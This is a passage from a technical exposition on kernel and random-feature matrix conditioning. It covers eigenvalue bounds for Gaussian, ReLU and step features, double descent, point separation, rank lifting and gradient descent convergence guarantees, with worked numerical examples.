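The constant 4 is valid if N and n are both above 25. With 100 points, η = 1/4 and δ = 0.01, the first part requires about 63,400 features and guarantees a condition number of at most 7. It also requires Q to be at least 4,000, which means at least 21 input dimensions when τ = ν = 1.

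To prove the first part, note that the off-diagonal entries of K have a mean square of 1/Q², so the expected sum of their squares is less than n²/Q². By Markov's inequality, K is then within η of the identity with probability at least 1 − δ, and the matrix Bernstein inequality shows that K_N is close to K. The second part follows because exp(iω · x) is symmetric in ω and x, so frequencies and data points can exchange roles.

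When N = n, the feature vectors of the first n − 1 points leave one direction of the N-dimensional space free. The last point's vector has squared length N, of which typically about 1 lies along that direction. Dividing by N shows that the smallest eigenvalue is at most about 1/n. It is usually much smaller, as the table shows, because this argument uses only one of the n points.

### Conditioning and test error in experiments

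Chen and Schaeffer also compared conditioning with test error, the error on new data. They fitted a linear function of three inputs from n = 100 points, with up to N = 500 features and no penalty. When several sets of weights fitted the data exactly, they chose the shortest. They used waves with and without label noise, as well as ReLU features, and averaged ten trials for each N. In every case the condition number and the test error both peaked at N = 100, and the test error was lowest at a larger N. This fall, rise and second fall of the test error as the model grows is called double descent.

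The experiment does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The inputs had variance 1 and the frequencies had variance 0.1, so Q was at most about 1.3, while the theorem requires values in the thousands. The published curves are rescaled, so they show where conditioning was worst but not whether it was good elsewhere. For the waves, it was probably poor elsewhere too, because a rough calculation from the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel gives the exact K a condition number above ten million, and adding features would not fix this.

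In a second experiment, with d = 50 and n = 150, Q was about 500 million, which does meet the condition. The singular values of the feature matrix stayed away from zero when N exceeded n by only a logarithmic factor. The theorem's explicit constants would require N/n to be several hundred.

Q also depends on the scale of the frequencies, so high dimension alone is not enough. If τν shrinks as 1/√d, which keeps ω · x at a typical size s₀, Q approaches exp(s₀²) as d grows. For s₀ = 1, this limit is only about 2.7.

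When N is above n, the condition on Q makes the kernel so narrow that fitting one training point has almost no effect elsewhere. This is how the theorem guarantees good conditioning, but it also makes the exact kernel nearly useless for prediction. For example, with Q = 4,000 and 100 labels of ±1, a new input has kernel values of about 1/4,000 with the training points, so the function that interpolates the labels typically has a magnitude of at most about 0.03 there.

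Chen and Schaeffer derive bounds on the test error that are proportional to (1 + 3η)/(1 − 3η), their upper limit on the condition number. They conclude that poor conditioning causes the peak in test error. The bounds support this only in part, because an upper limit on the error can rise when the error does not. Liao, Needell and Schaeffer (2025), in *Cauchy Random Features for Operator Learning in Sobolev Space*, apply the same approach to frequencies drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which correspond to the Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences. They again assume more features than points, and their error bounds also depend on the condition number.

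### An exact account of the peak

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error instead of bounding it. The inputs and weight vectors are uniform on spheres, and the number of features N, the sample size n and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportions. The labels come from a linear function, optionally with a random nonlinear part and noise, and ridge regression fits the output weights. For each penalty λ > 0, the test error converges to a value given by an explicit formula, which agreed closely with simulations.

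When the penalty λ is very small, the error given by the formula peaks sharply at N = n, even without label noise. Mei and Montanari divide the error into variance, which comes from the noise, and bias, which remains after averaging over the noise. In ordinary linear regression with random inputs, only the variance diverges at the threshold. With random features, both diverge as λ shrinks to zero. One reason is that N features cannot represent the target exactly. The part they miss appears in the labels, and fitting the labels exactly magnifies that part just as it magnifies noise.

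With N = n, a finite draw of features produces a K_N with eigenvalues close to zero, even though the eigenvalues of the exact kernel matrix K stay away from zero. For ReLU units, the part of the activation that is neither constant nor linear has a mean square of about 0.09. In this limit, that part acts almost like independent noise at each data point, which adds about 0.09 to every eigenvalue of K and so keeps λmin(K) away from zero. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularization.

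A ridge penalty limits the magnification directly. Suppose that the labels have a component of size b along an eigenvector of K_N with eigenvalue e. Without a penalty, fitting it takes weights of length b/√e. With a penalty, the length is

b√e/(e + nλ) ≤ b/(2√(nλ)).

For e = 0.0000003, the smallest eigenvalue in the table at N = n, the weights have length 1,800b without a penalty. With a penalty of nλ = 1, their length is at most 0.5b for any e.

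In the curves that Mei and Montanari calculate from the formula, the peak shrinks as λ increases. If λ takes its best value for each N, the peak disappears and the test error falls steadily as features are added. The test error is always lowest when N is much larger than n. The best λ is positive when the noise is strong but approaches zero when the noise is weak enough, in which case nearly interpolating the labels is optimal. Double descent therefore results from too little regularization when the number of features is close to the number of data points.

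The proof holds λ fixed while N, n and d grow, then lets λ shrink to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture that exact interpolation, with λ = 0 from the start, has the same limit.

### When random neurons lie too close together

When there are more data points than features, the stability of the weights depends on how different the features are from one another. The relevant matrix is N × N, where N is the number of features, and each entry is the product of two features averaged over the inputs. Liu, Mao and Xu (2025) studied this matrix in *Condition Numbers and Eigenvalue Spectra of Shallow Networks on Spheres* for frozen hidden units with weight vectors of length 1 and inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere.

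If the weight vectors and their mirror images are evenly spread, the condition number for ReLU units grows as N^((d+2)/(d−1)). For three input dimensions (d = 3), this is N^2.5, so doubling N multiplies the condition number by almost six. The same units approximate sufficiently smooth functions with an error of order N^(−1.25). The condition number therefore grows as the inverse square of the error, so halving the error quadruples it.

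Independent random weight vectors cover the sphere as well as evenly spread ones up to a logarithmic factor, and they approximate functions nearly as well. But some random vectors lie much closer together. The smallest distance between N random vectors in d dimensions is typically of order N^(−2/(d−1)), compared with N^(−1/(d−1)) for evenly spread ones. For 1,000 vectors in three dimensions, the closest random pair is typically about 0.002 apart, while a regular arrangement has a spacing of about 0.12.

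Liu, Mao and Xu prove a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue that is proportional to the cube of the smallest distance between vectors, counting their mirror images. In three dimensions, the bound is of order N^(−1.5) for evenly spread vectors and N^(−3) for random ones. They conclude that conditioning can deteriorate significantly, but a smaller lower bound does not prove that the condition number is worse, and their experiments used only evenly spread vectors.

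Conditioning is typically worse when the weight vectors are random than when they are evenly spread. If the two closest units, at distance r, have output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 and all other units have weight 0, the mean square of the resulting function in d dimensions is at most r²/(2d), because a ReLU never changes by more than its input does. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore also at most r²/(2d). In three dimensions with N units, it is typically of order N^(−2) or less for random vectors, compared with N^(−1.5) for evenly spread ones. The largest eigenvalue is at least N/16 in both cases, so the condition number for random vectors typically grows at least as fast as N³, instead of N^2.5.

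Pairs of nearly identical units matter mainly when the number of features N is smaller than the number of training points n. They make individual weights hard to determine, although a ridge penalty reduces this problem. When N exceeds n and the goal is to fit the n labels, such pairs are redundant but harmless, because adding zᵢzᵢᵀ to a sum never lowers any of its eigenvalues. Nearly identical inputs are more serious because they make λmin(K) itself small.

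## How the distance between data points affects conditioning

When nearly identical inputs make λmin(K) small, adding features cannot raise it. Its size depends on the kernel as well as on the distance between the inputs.

### Two points

For the Gaussian kernel with τ = 1, two points at distance r = 0.1 have a kernel value of exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.995. The kernel matrix K therefore has eigenvalues of about 1.995 and 0.005, and a condition number of about 400. For small distances, λmin is about τ²r²/2, so halving the distance divides λmin by about four.

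Step features, whose values are 0 or 1, separate close points better. Their kernel, without the factor of 2 in the arc-cosine kernel, is (1 − θ/π)/2, with the angle θ in radians. For two points, λmin is therefore

1/2 − (1 − θ/π)/2 = θ/(2π).

For θ = 0.1, this is 0.016, and the condition number is about 62. Halving the angle only halves λmin.

For two points, λmin is half the average of (ψ(ω, x) − ψ(ω, y))². The two kernels differ because their features change differently between x and y. A wave feature changes by an amount roughly proportional to the distance r, so its average squared change is roughly proportional to r². A step feature changes by 1 with probability θ/π and otherwise stays the same, so its average squared change is θ/π.

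### The closest pair and its neighbours

In a larger dataset, the closest pair sets an upper limit on λmin(K). The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of cᵀKc over all vectors c of length 1. Some of these vectors are zero everywhere except at two points, so λmin(K) cannot exceed the smallest eigenvalue of the 2-by-2 matrix for those points. This is a case of Cauchy's interlacing theorem. For the Gaussian kernel, it gives

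λmin(K) ≤ 1 − exp(−τ²s²/2).

With τ = 1, one pair of points 0.1 apart in a set of 1,000 is enough to bring λmin(K) down to 0.005, the value at which the Chernoff bound required 18 million features.

Groups of close points can be much worse conditioned than a single close pair. If three points are spaced 0.1 apart on a line, combining them with coefficients proportional to 1, −2 and 1 almost cancels any feature that is nearly linear over this short distance, so λmin is at most 0.00005 for the Gaussian kernel with τ = 1. With more points, similar combinations also cancel quadratic and higher terms. For eleven points spaced 0.1 apart, λmin is below 10⁻¹⁶, too small for standard 16-digit arithmetic to resolve.

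Groups of three nearby inputs also worsen the conditioning of ReLU features, but larger groups have less effect. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) considers three directions in a plane, each at an angle θ to the next. With coefficients 1, −2cos θ and 1, the three ReLU values cancel exactly unless w · x has opposite signs at the two outer inputs. This happens with probability 2θ/π, and the sum then has a size of order θ, so its average square is of order θ³. For small θ, this is less than the θ²/4 that the closest pair alone would allow.

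The table gives λmin for points 0.1 apart. The points lie on a line for the Gaussian kernel and are directions in a plane for the other two kernels.

| Number of points | Gaussian kernel, τ = 1 | ReLU features | Step features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0024 | 0.016 |
| 3 | at most 0.00005 | at most 0.00007 | at least 0.008 |
| 11 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | at most 0.00007 | at least 0.008 |

A tiny λmin does little harm if close points have similar labels, because then only a small part of Y lies along the eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) uses the alignment between labels and eigenvectors to derive a convergence bound that depends on all the eigenvalues. In experiments on several datasets, the bound closely matched actual training and was much tighter than worst-case bounds. A guarantee for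 arbitrary labels still needs a lower bound on λmin.

### Separated points and the Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel has a large λmin if τ is large enough compared with 1/s. Chen, Schaeffer and Ward (2022), in *Concentration of Random Feature Matrices in High-Dimensions*, prove this for complex waves exp(iω · x) and any n points that are at least s apart. Suppose that

τ² ≥ (2/s²) ln(n/η) and N ≥ C₀η⁻² n ln(2n/δ),

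where η is between 0 and 1, and C₀ can be 6 if n is at least 9. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every eigenvalue of K_N is within 2η of 1. For η = 1/4, the condition number is at most 3.

One η in this result is the distance between K and the identity matrix, which Gershgorin's theorem bounds. According to this theorem, every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies close to one of the diagonal entries Kᵢᵢ: the distance is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i. To see why, take an eigenvector c with eigenvalue e, and let cᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of the equation Kc = ec gives

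(e − Kᵢᵢ) cᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} Kᵢⱼ cⱼ.

Since |cⱼ| ≤ |cᵢ| for every j, dividing by cᵢ proves the theorem. Here the diagonal entries are 1, and each off-diagonal entry is at most exp(−τ²s²/2), which is at most η/n by the condition on τ. The off-diagonal entries in each row therefore sum to less than η.

The other η bounds the distance between K_N and K. Since the largest eigenvalue of K is now at most 1 + η, the matrix Bernstein inequality gives a failure probability of at most 2n exp(−Nη²/(5n + 9)), which is below δ for the stated N.

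For 1,000 points, η = 1/4 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 1.2 million features and a τ of at least 4.1/s. It does not require random inputs, unlike the 2021 result of Chen and Schaeffer, and the dimension d does not appear in it.

High dimension helps by keeping random points apart. If the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates with variance γ²/d, their typical length is γ in any dimension. Chen and colleagues show that if d exceeds a constant times ln(n/δ), all squared distances between inputs are at least γ²/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition on τ becomes τγ ≥ 2√ln(n/η), so τγ must be at least about 5.8 in the example.

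Chen and colleagues ran experiments with 100 such points, γ = 1, frequencies with τ = 3, and 500 or 5,000 features. In three dimensions, the smallest singular values of the feature matrix were close to zero. In six or more dimensions, the singular values were between about 0.5 and 2, so the condition number of K_N was at most about 16, even though τ was smaller than the theorem requires. The closest two of 100 such points are typically about 0.07 apart in three dimensions and 0.5 in twelve.

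As in the 2021 result, good conditioning comes with poor prediction between the training points, even between the closest two. At the smallest τ the theorem allows, the kernel's value for the closest two points is η/n, or 1/4,000 in the example with 1,000 points. If both have the label 1, the function that interpolates the labels falls to about 0.25 halfway between them. With a million points, it falls to about 0.04.

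One way to predict better is to add a narrow kernel to a smooth one. The smooth part predicts between the points, while the narrow part raises λmin and lets the function fit each label with a thin spike. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies a "spiky" kernel of this kind, which Haas and colleagues proposed in 2023. The fitted function's average error on new inputs approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, even though it interpolates noisy labels. But Hou and colleagues prove that if an adversary can move each new input slightly, for example onto a spike, the expected squared error becomes infinite after a finite training time.

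### ReLU networks on a sphere

*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) proves bounds for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which is relevant when all the weights are trained. The kernel's Gram matrix is the sum of two positive semidefinite matrices. The first comes from the derivatives with respect to the output weights and is the Gram matrix of ReLU random features. The second comes from the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights, which are step features multiplied by the input x. Its entries are (xᵢ · xⱼ)(1 − θᵢⱼ/π)/2, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs.

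All inputs have length 1. The separation s counts mirror images, so both ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖xᵢ + xⱼ‖ are at least s for any two inputs. Let s′ be the smallest distance without mirror images. If d is at least 3 and the network is wide enough, then with high probability λmin is, up to constant factors,

- at least s²(1 + d ln(1/s)/ln d)⁻³;
- at most s′.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the inputs are generated and holds even if d stays fixed as n grows. The upper bound comes from the closest pair of inputs, whose step features differ with probability proportional to the angle between the two inputs.

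The lower bound needs the stricter definition of separation because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for the ReLU. For any two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is therefore a linear function of x, whatever the width and the weights. A single mirror pair, x and −x, causes no difficulty because a linear function can take any value at one point, but several pairs can conflict. One example is the six corners of a regular hexagon centred on the origin, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. To fit these labels, f(x) − f(−x) would have to equal 2, −2 and 2 at three consecutive corners. But the middle corner is the sum of its two neighbours, so a linear function that equals 2 at both neighbours must equal 4 there. No such network can fit these labels, and λmin is zero, even though neighbouring corners are 60 degrees apart.

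*On the extreme eigenvalues of the Gram Matrix in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) finds a similar difference for networks that solve the Poisson equation, a standard differential equation. Nearly identical points make the Gram matrix nearly singular, but opposite points don't necessarily do so. A point at the origin also makes the matrix singular, because that point's row is zero when the network has no biases.

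Biases remove the problem with mirror images. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) applies the separation bound to networks with biases by appending a 1 to each input and rescaling the result to length 1. The rescaled inputs all lie in one half of a sphere. If the original inputs have length at most A, no rescaled input is close to another's mirror image, and the angle between any two is at least s/(1 + A²).

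**The proof of the lower bound.** Multiplying the entries of the step kernel's matrix by xᵢ · xⱼ cannot lower its smallest eigenvalue, because the inputs have length 1. It is therefore enough to bound the step kernel. For any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ,

cᵀKc = E[H(u)²],

where u is a random direction and H(u) is the sum of the coefficients of all points in the hemisphere centred on u. A small eigenvalue means that the coefficients nearly cancel in almost every hemisphere.

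Karhadkar and colleagues show that this cancellation is limited by using spherical harmonics, polynomials on the sphere that play the role of waves. The step from coefficients to hemisphere sums multiplies each harmonic by a fixed number κ, which shrinks as the degree of the polynomial grows. If the points are s apart, the P harmonics up to some degree can tell them apart, in the sense that

Σₐ (Σᵢ cᵢ gₐ(xᵢ))² ≥ P/2

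for every c of length 1, where g₁, …, g_P are the harmonics. It follows that λmin is at least P/2 times the smallest κ² among them. Closer points require polynomials of higher degree, for which κ is smaller.

Mirror images matter because κ is zero for every even degree above zero, so the proof uses only odd degrees. Odd harmonics satisfy g(−x) = −g(x), so a coefficient of 1 at x gives the same result as a coefficient of −1 at −x.

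For deeper networks in which no layer is wider than the one before, Karhadkar and colleagues prove a lower bound that falls as s⁴ instead of s². The rate is weaker because their proof uses only the first layer's ReLU features. Their upper bound does not depend on the separation. Depth may actually improve conditioning. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) shows that ReLU units make the angle between the gradients of two similar inputs larger than the angle between the inputs, and that adding layers strengthens this effect. With one hidden layer, inputs 0.01 radians apart have gradients about 0.06 radians apart. In the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth, the angle between gradients is the same for every pair of distinct inputs.

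### Random points in low and high dimension

For n uniform points on the sphere, the closest distance shrinks as n^(−2/(d−1)), just as it does for random weight vectors. Leaving out logarithms, Karhadkar and colleagues' lower bound on λmin is then n^(−4/(d−1)) and their upper bound is n^(−2/(d−1)). With failure probability δ, the full lower bound is

(1 + ln(n/δ)/ln d)⁻³ (δ²/n⁴)^(1/(d−1)).

The table evaluates these formulas for 10,000 points and δ = 0.01, leaving out constant factors, which the theorem does not specify.

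| Dimension d | Typical angle between the closest pair | Lower bound, n^(−4/(d−1)) | Full lower bound | Full upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.013° | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 10° | 0.017 | 0.00002 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 59° | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

For 10,000 random points in three dimensions, even the upper bound on λmin is small, so the kernel matrix is badly conditioned. In 100 dimensions, the closest pair is typically 59 degrees apart, and λmin need not be small. Up to logarithms, λmin stays away from zero as n grows exactly when d grows at least as fast as ln n. For 10,000 points in ten dimensions, the logarithms and the failure probability reduce the guaranteed lower bound almost a thousandfold, so the rate without them is misleading.

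### Sharper bounds from 2026

The lower bound of order s² and the upper bound of order s′ leave a large gap for close points. *Tight Worst-Case Bounds for the Smallest Eigenvalue of ReLU NTK Gram Matrices* (Zhao Song, 2026) closes most of this gap for the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the hidden weights. Becchetti and colleagues report that Song's lower bound is of order θ/√ln n when all angles between inputs lie between θ and π − θ, and that a matching example shows that it is sharp in the worst case. The bound does not explicitly involve the input dimension. For 10,000 uniform points in three dimensions, it raises the lower bound from order 10⁻⁸ to order 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms.

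Becchetti and colleagues extend the argument to the random features themselves. Write t for xᵢ · xⱼ, the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The step kernel is then a power series,

k = 1/4 + (1/(2π)) (t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …).

Applying any one power to all the entries of the matrix of cosines gives another positive semidefinite matrix. Since every coefficient in the series is positive or zero, discarding the low powers can only lower the eigenvalues. In what remains, from power p upward, each off-diagonal entry is at most (cos θ)^p times the diagonal entry. Once

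p ≥ ln(2n)/ln(1/cos θ),

the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to at most half the diagonal entry. Gershgorin's theorem then shows that λmin is at least half the sum of the remaining coefficients. This sum falls as 1/√p, and p is of order (ln n)/θ², so λmin is at least of order θ/√ln n.

For example, with 1,000 inputs and θ = 0.1, p is about 1,520. The remaining coefficients add up to 0.0033, so λmin is at least 0.0016. If the angle between the closest pair of inputs is exactly 0.1, λmin is also at most 0.016.

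The high powers act like a Gaussian kernel with a large τ, because under them all distinct points are almost unrelated. The step kernel also contains low powers, which vary smoothly and allow prediction between the points. On the unit sphere, the Gaussian kernel is also a power series, but its coefficients are proportional to τ^(2p)/p!. With τ = 1, these coefficients shrink so fast that the high powers contribute almost nothing, which is why eleven points were enough to make λmin negligible.

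The coefficients fall faster for ReLU features than for step features, and the same proof gives a lower bound of order θ³/(ln n)^(3/2). The example with three directions shows that the power of θ cannot be improved. This exponent matches the cube in Liu, Mao and Xu's bound for the weight vectors of frozen ReLU units, since data and weights can exchange roles here. They also obtained the first power of the distance for evenly spread step units in a fixed dimension. Whether the logarithm is necessary for ReLU features remains open, since Song's matching example applies only to the derivative matrix.

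### When the approximate matrix is invertible

Fitting arbitrary labels exactly requires only that K_N be invertible, however small its smallest eigenvalue. Becchetti and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ once

N ≥ (8π/θ) max{n, 4 ln(1/δ)}.

For 1,000 inputs with θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 251,000 features are enough in any dimension, whether the features are steps, ReLU units or powers of ReLU units. An earlier bound for ±1 features grew exponentially with n.

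The proof adds one feature at a time. As long as the feature vectors z₁, z₂, … do not span all n dimensions, some nonzero vector c is perpendicular to all of them. The next feature raises the rank if its value at c,

F(w) = Σᵢ cᵢ σ(w · xᵢ),

is not zero. Becchetti and colleagues show that this has a probability of at least θ/(4π):

1. Each input xᵢ with cᵢ ≠ 0 defines a plane through the origin, made up of the weights w with w · xᵢ = 0. Together, these planes divide the space of weights into regions.
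2. For step features, F is constant within each region and changes by cᵢ across the plane of xᵢ. It therefore cannot be zero in two neighbouring regions.
3. Draw a Gaussian weight vector w, and move it slightly to obtain a second vector w′ with the same distribution. For a suitable size of the move, exactly one plane separates w from w′ with probability at least θ/(2π).
4. In that case, F is nonzero for at least one of the two vectors. Since both have the same distribution, F(w) is nonzero with probability at least half of θ/(2π).

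Reaching full rank therefore takes at most 4πn/θ features on average. For ReLU units, F can vary within a region, but it still cannot be zero throughout two neighbouring regions. Becchetti and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 to help extend this step from ±1 features to the other activations. The argument fails if σ is a single power such as z or z², because the features then span only a limited number of dimensions. With σ(z) = z, for example, the rank is at most d.

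At least n features are always necessary, and with ±1 features, two inputs at angle θ require a number proportional to 1/θ. The bound is therefore optimal in n for fixed θ, and in θ for a fixed number of points. These two facts do not show that a number proportional to n/θ is necessary when n is large and θ is small.

The rank theorem gives no lower bound on λmin(K_N), so the weights can still be large even when K_N is invertible. For step features in the same example, combining λmin(K) ≥ 0.0016 with the Chernoff bound guarantees that λmin(K_N) is at least 0.0008, but this requires over 50 million features, compared with 251,000 for invertibility. For ReLU units, Becchetti and colleagues' guarantee of a stable fit requires n/θ³ features up to logarithms, while their guarantee of an exact fit requires n/θ, so the difference grows as the points get closer.

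## Fitting the data by training only the output weights

If the hidden layer is frozen and K_N is invertible, some choice of output weights fits the labels exactly. Gradient descent finds such weights because the squared error is a convex function of them. The speed of convergence and the number of features required for a guarantee depend on what one assumes about the labels.

### How gradient descent reduces the error

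As before, Z is the n-by-N matrix with entries ψ(ωⱼ, xᵢ)/√N, so the predictions on the training points are Za and K_N = ZZᵀ. The loss is

L(a) = ½‖Za − Y‖².

A step of size h replaces a by a − hZᵀ(Za − Y). Multiplying by Z and subtracting Y gives the effect on the error vector eₜ = Zaₜ − Y:

eₜ₊₁ = (I − hK_N) eₜ.

Each step therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 − hμ, independently of the other eigenvectors. With h = 1/λmax, the slowest direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, where κ is the condition number of K_N. Since 1 − 1/κ is at most exp(−1/κ),

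‖eₜ‖ ≤ exp(−t/κ) ‖e₀‖,

and κ ln(1/ε) steps reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial length.

In the earlier model with 1,000 points and independent feature values, 10,000 features give a condition number of 3.7, so 18 steps reduce the error a hundredfold. The same reduction takes about 160 steps with 2,000 features, about 8,100 steps with 1,100 features, and more than 46 million steps with 1,000 features. In the example from Chen and Schaeffer, with 100 points and 63,400 waves, the condition number is at most 7, so 33 steps are enough.

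If the weights start at zero, they converge to the shortest vector that fits the labels. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, write down the whole path for very small steps. If the labels have a component of size b along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the weights used to fit it have length

b(1 − exp(−μt))/√μ

at time t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. A small eigenvalue makes the final length b/√μ large, but the weights take a time of order 1/μ to reach it. At any time t, the length is at most b√t. Stopping early therefore limits the weights much as a ridge penalty with nλ = 1/t does.

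This delays the peak in test error at N = n. Ma and colleagues fitted 500 images of handwritten zeros and ones with ReLU features. For the shortest exact fit, the test error peaked sharply at 500 features. Gradient descent produced only a very small bump after a million steps, and the peak appeared only after about 100 million.

Training also favors small norms in classification. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) states that as the number of features and the training time grow, the rescaled fitted function converges to the function of smallest kernel norm that separates the two classes.

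### Fitting any labels

One way to a guarantee is to assume nothing about the labels and rely on λmin(K). With the number of features from the Chernoff bound, 8C²(n/λmin(K)) ln(n/δ), λmin(K_N) is at least λmin(K)/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest eigenvalue of K_N is at most C²n, so h = 1/(C²n) is a safe step size. Starting from zero weights, the error then satisfies

‖eₜ‖ ≤ exp(−tλmin(K)/(2C²n)) ‖Y‖.

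The training error goes to zero for every set of labels, and reducing it to a fraction ε of its initial value takes at most (2C²n/λmin(K)) ln(1/ε) steps. For 1,000 points with C = λmin(K) = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bounds give 92,000 features and about 9,200 steps for a hundredfold reduction. If λmin(K) is 0.005, both numbers are 200 times as large.

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, use the frozen model as a reference for networks that train both layers. They protect the smallest eigenvalue by bounding the error in every entry of the Gram matrix. In the present notation, their condition is

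N ≥ 8 (n/λmin(K))² ln(2n²/δ)

for features of size at most 1. It preserves three quarters of λmin(K) instead of half, but in the example with λmin(K) = 1 it requires 153 million features.

This argument works for any labels, including random ones, so it cannot show that the network will predict well on new inputs. E and colleagues conclude that very wide networks in this regime can always fit random labels, but generalize only if the target function lies in the right kernel space.

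### Fitting labels that come from a function of bounded norm

The other way is to assume that some function f with ‖f‖ ≤ M fits the labels, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ). By the truncation argument with Bernstein's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ there are weights a* whose predictions are within ε of every label, provided that

N ≥ (40C²M²/(3ε²)) ln(2n/δ).

Gradient descent may end up far from a*, but convexity ensures that it reaches a loss nearly as low. E and colleagues prove this for very small steps with the quantity

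J(t) = t(L(aₜ) − L(a*)) + ½‖aₜ − a*‖².

Its rate of change has three parts:

- L(aₜ) − L(a*), from the factor t;
- −t‖∇L(aₜ)‖², because the loss falls along the path;
- −⟨aₜ − a*, ∇L(aₜ)⟩, from the change in the distance to a*.

For a convex loss, L(aₜ) − L(a*) is at most ⟨aₜ − a*, ∇L(aₜ)⟩. The first and third parts therefore add up to zero or less, and J never increases. Comparing J(t) with J(0) for a start at zero gives

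L(aₜ) ≤ L(a*) + ‖a*‖²/(2t).

The same bound holds for T steps of size h = 1/(C²n), with t = hT.

The truncation lemma guarantees only that a* has length at most 2CM²/ε. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the squared coefficients improves this: for the stated N, ‖a*‖² is at most 2M², with an additional failure probability of at most δ/(2n). After

T = 2C²M²/ε²

steps, the mean squared error is then at most 2ε². For C = M = 1, ε = 0.1, 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, this takes 16,300 features and 200 steps, and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.14.

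The bound does not involve λmin(K), so nearly identical inputs do not weaken it if their labels are compatible with a small M. However, it limits only the average error. If the labels are 1 and −1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so guaranteeing that every sign is correct requires a mean squared error below 1/n. The N needed for this grows in proportion to n, and is about 33 million for 1,000 points and M = 10.

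A different loss avoids this growth. Let each training point contribute max(0, ½ − yᵢf_N(xᵢ))², where f_N is the fitted function, so that the contribution is zero once the prediction has the right sign and a size of at least ½. Weights a* whose predictions are accurate to within ½ now have zero loss, and N = (160C²M²/3) ln(2n/δ) features are enough for such weights to exist. The proof above still applies because it uses only convexity. Slightly more than 8nC²M² steps therefore guarantee the right sign at every training point. In the example with M = 10, this takes 65,000 features and 800,000 steps.

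Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, developed this approach for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at each step. Earlier papers had used the approach to analyse training only the last layer. Daniely proved that ordinary SGD on all layers also does nearly as well as the best function of bounded norm, given a large enough network and small enough steps. Because each step uses new examples, the result also applies to error on new data.

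The guaranteed class includes polynomials of any fixed degree whose coefficients are not too large, but it is small compared with what a network can represent. Daniely measures the size of a class by the number of examples needed to learn it. For a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and d hidden units, this number is of order d^(1/3) for the guaranteed class and d² for all functions the network can compute. With d = 1,000, these are 10 and a million, ignoring constants.

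### Arbitrary labels as the worst case

The smallest norm of a function that fits given labels connects the two guarantees. If K is invertible, the function of smallest norm that fits Y exactly has coefficients α = K⁻¹Y, so its squared norm is

αᵀKα = YᵀK⁻¹Y = Σⱼ (uⱼ · Y)²/λⱼ ≤ ‖Y‖²/λmin(K),

where uⱼ and λⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. Arbitrary labels therefore satisfy the second assumption with M = ‖Y‖/√λmin(K), and labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue require exactly this norm.

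For labels of 1 and −1, ‖Y‖² = n, so M² is at most n/λmin(K). Substituting this into the second guarantee gives a number of features proportional to C²(n/λmin(K)) ln(2n/δ)/ε². Up to constants, this is the number in the first guarantee multiplied by 1/ε². The number of steps also matches up to constants, except that the second guarantee has 1/ε² where the first has ln(1/ε). The first guarantee is better for high accuracy because, once K_N is well conditioned, the same features fit the labels exactly.

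Most labels that matter in practice are far from the worst case. For the two nearby points with a kernel value of 0.99, the labels 1 and 1 give M² ≈ 1, while 1 and −1 give M² = 200. If the labels come from a function f* in the kernel space, YᵀK⁻¹Y never exceeds ‖f*‖², no matter how many points there are or how close together they lie. For independent random labels of 1 and −1, the average of YᵀK⁻¹Y is the sum of all 1/λⱼ. When k(x, x) = 1, this sum is at least n, even if the kernel matrix is perfectly conditioned.

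The table compares the guarantees for 1,000 points, C = 1, δ = 0.01 and a root-mean-square error of at most 0.14. In the case of arbitrary labels, each label is 1 or −1.

| Assumption | Features | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any labels, λmin(K) = 1 | 92,000 | 3,900 |
| Any labels, λmin(K) = 0.005 | 18 million | 780,000 |
| Labels from a function of norm 1 | 16,300 | 200 |
| Labels from a function of norm 10 | 1.6 million | 20,000 |

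When λmin(K) = 0.005, the second guarantee requires fewer features if M is below about 34. Both guarantees apply to the same algorithm with the same step size, so training does not need to be adapted to the labels.

The connection holds for networks that also train their hidden weights. Daniely's 2019 paper refines its argument for functions of bounded norm to prove that such networks can memorize random labels. Margin-based results for fully trained networks likewise assume that some function separates the classes well, instead of relying on λmin.

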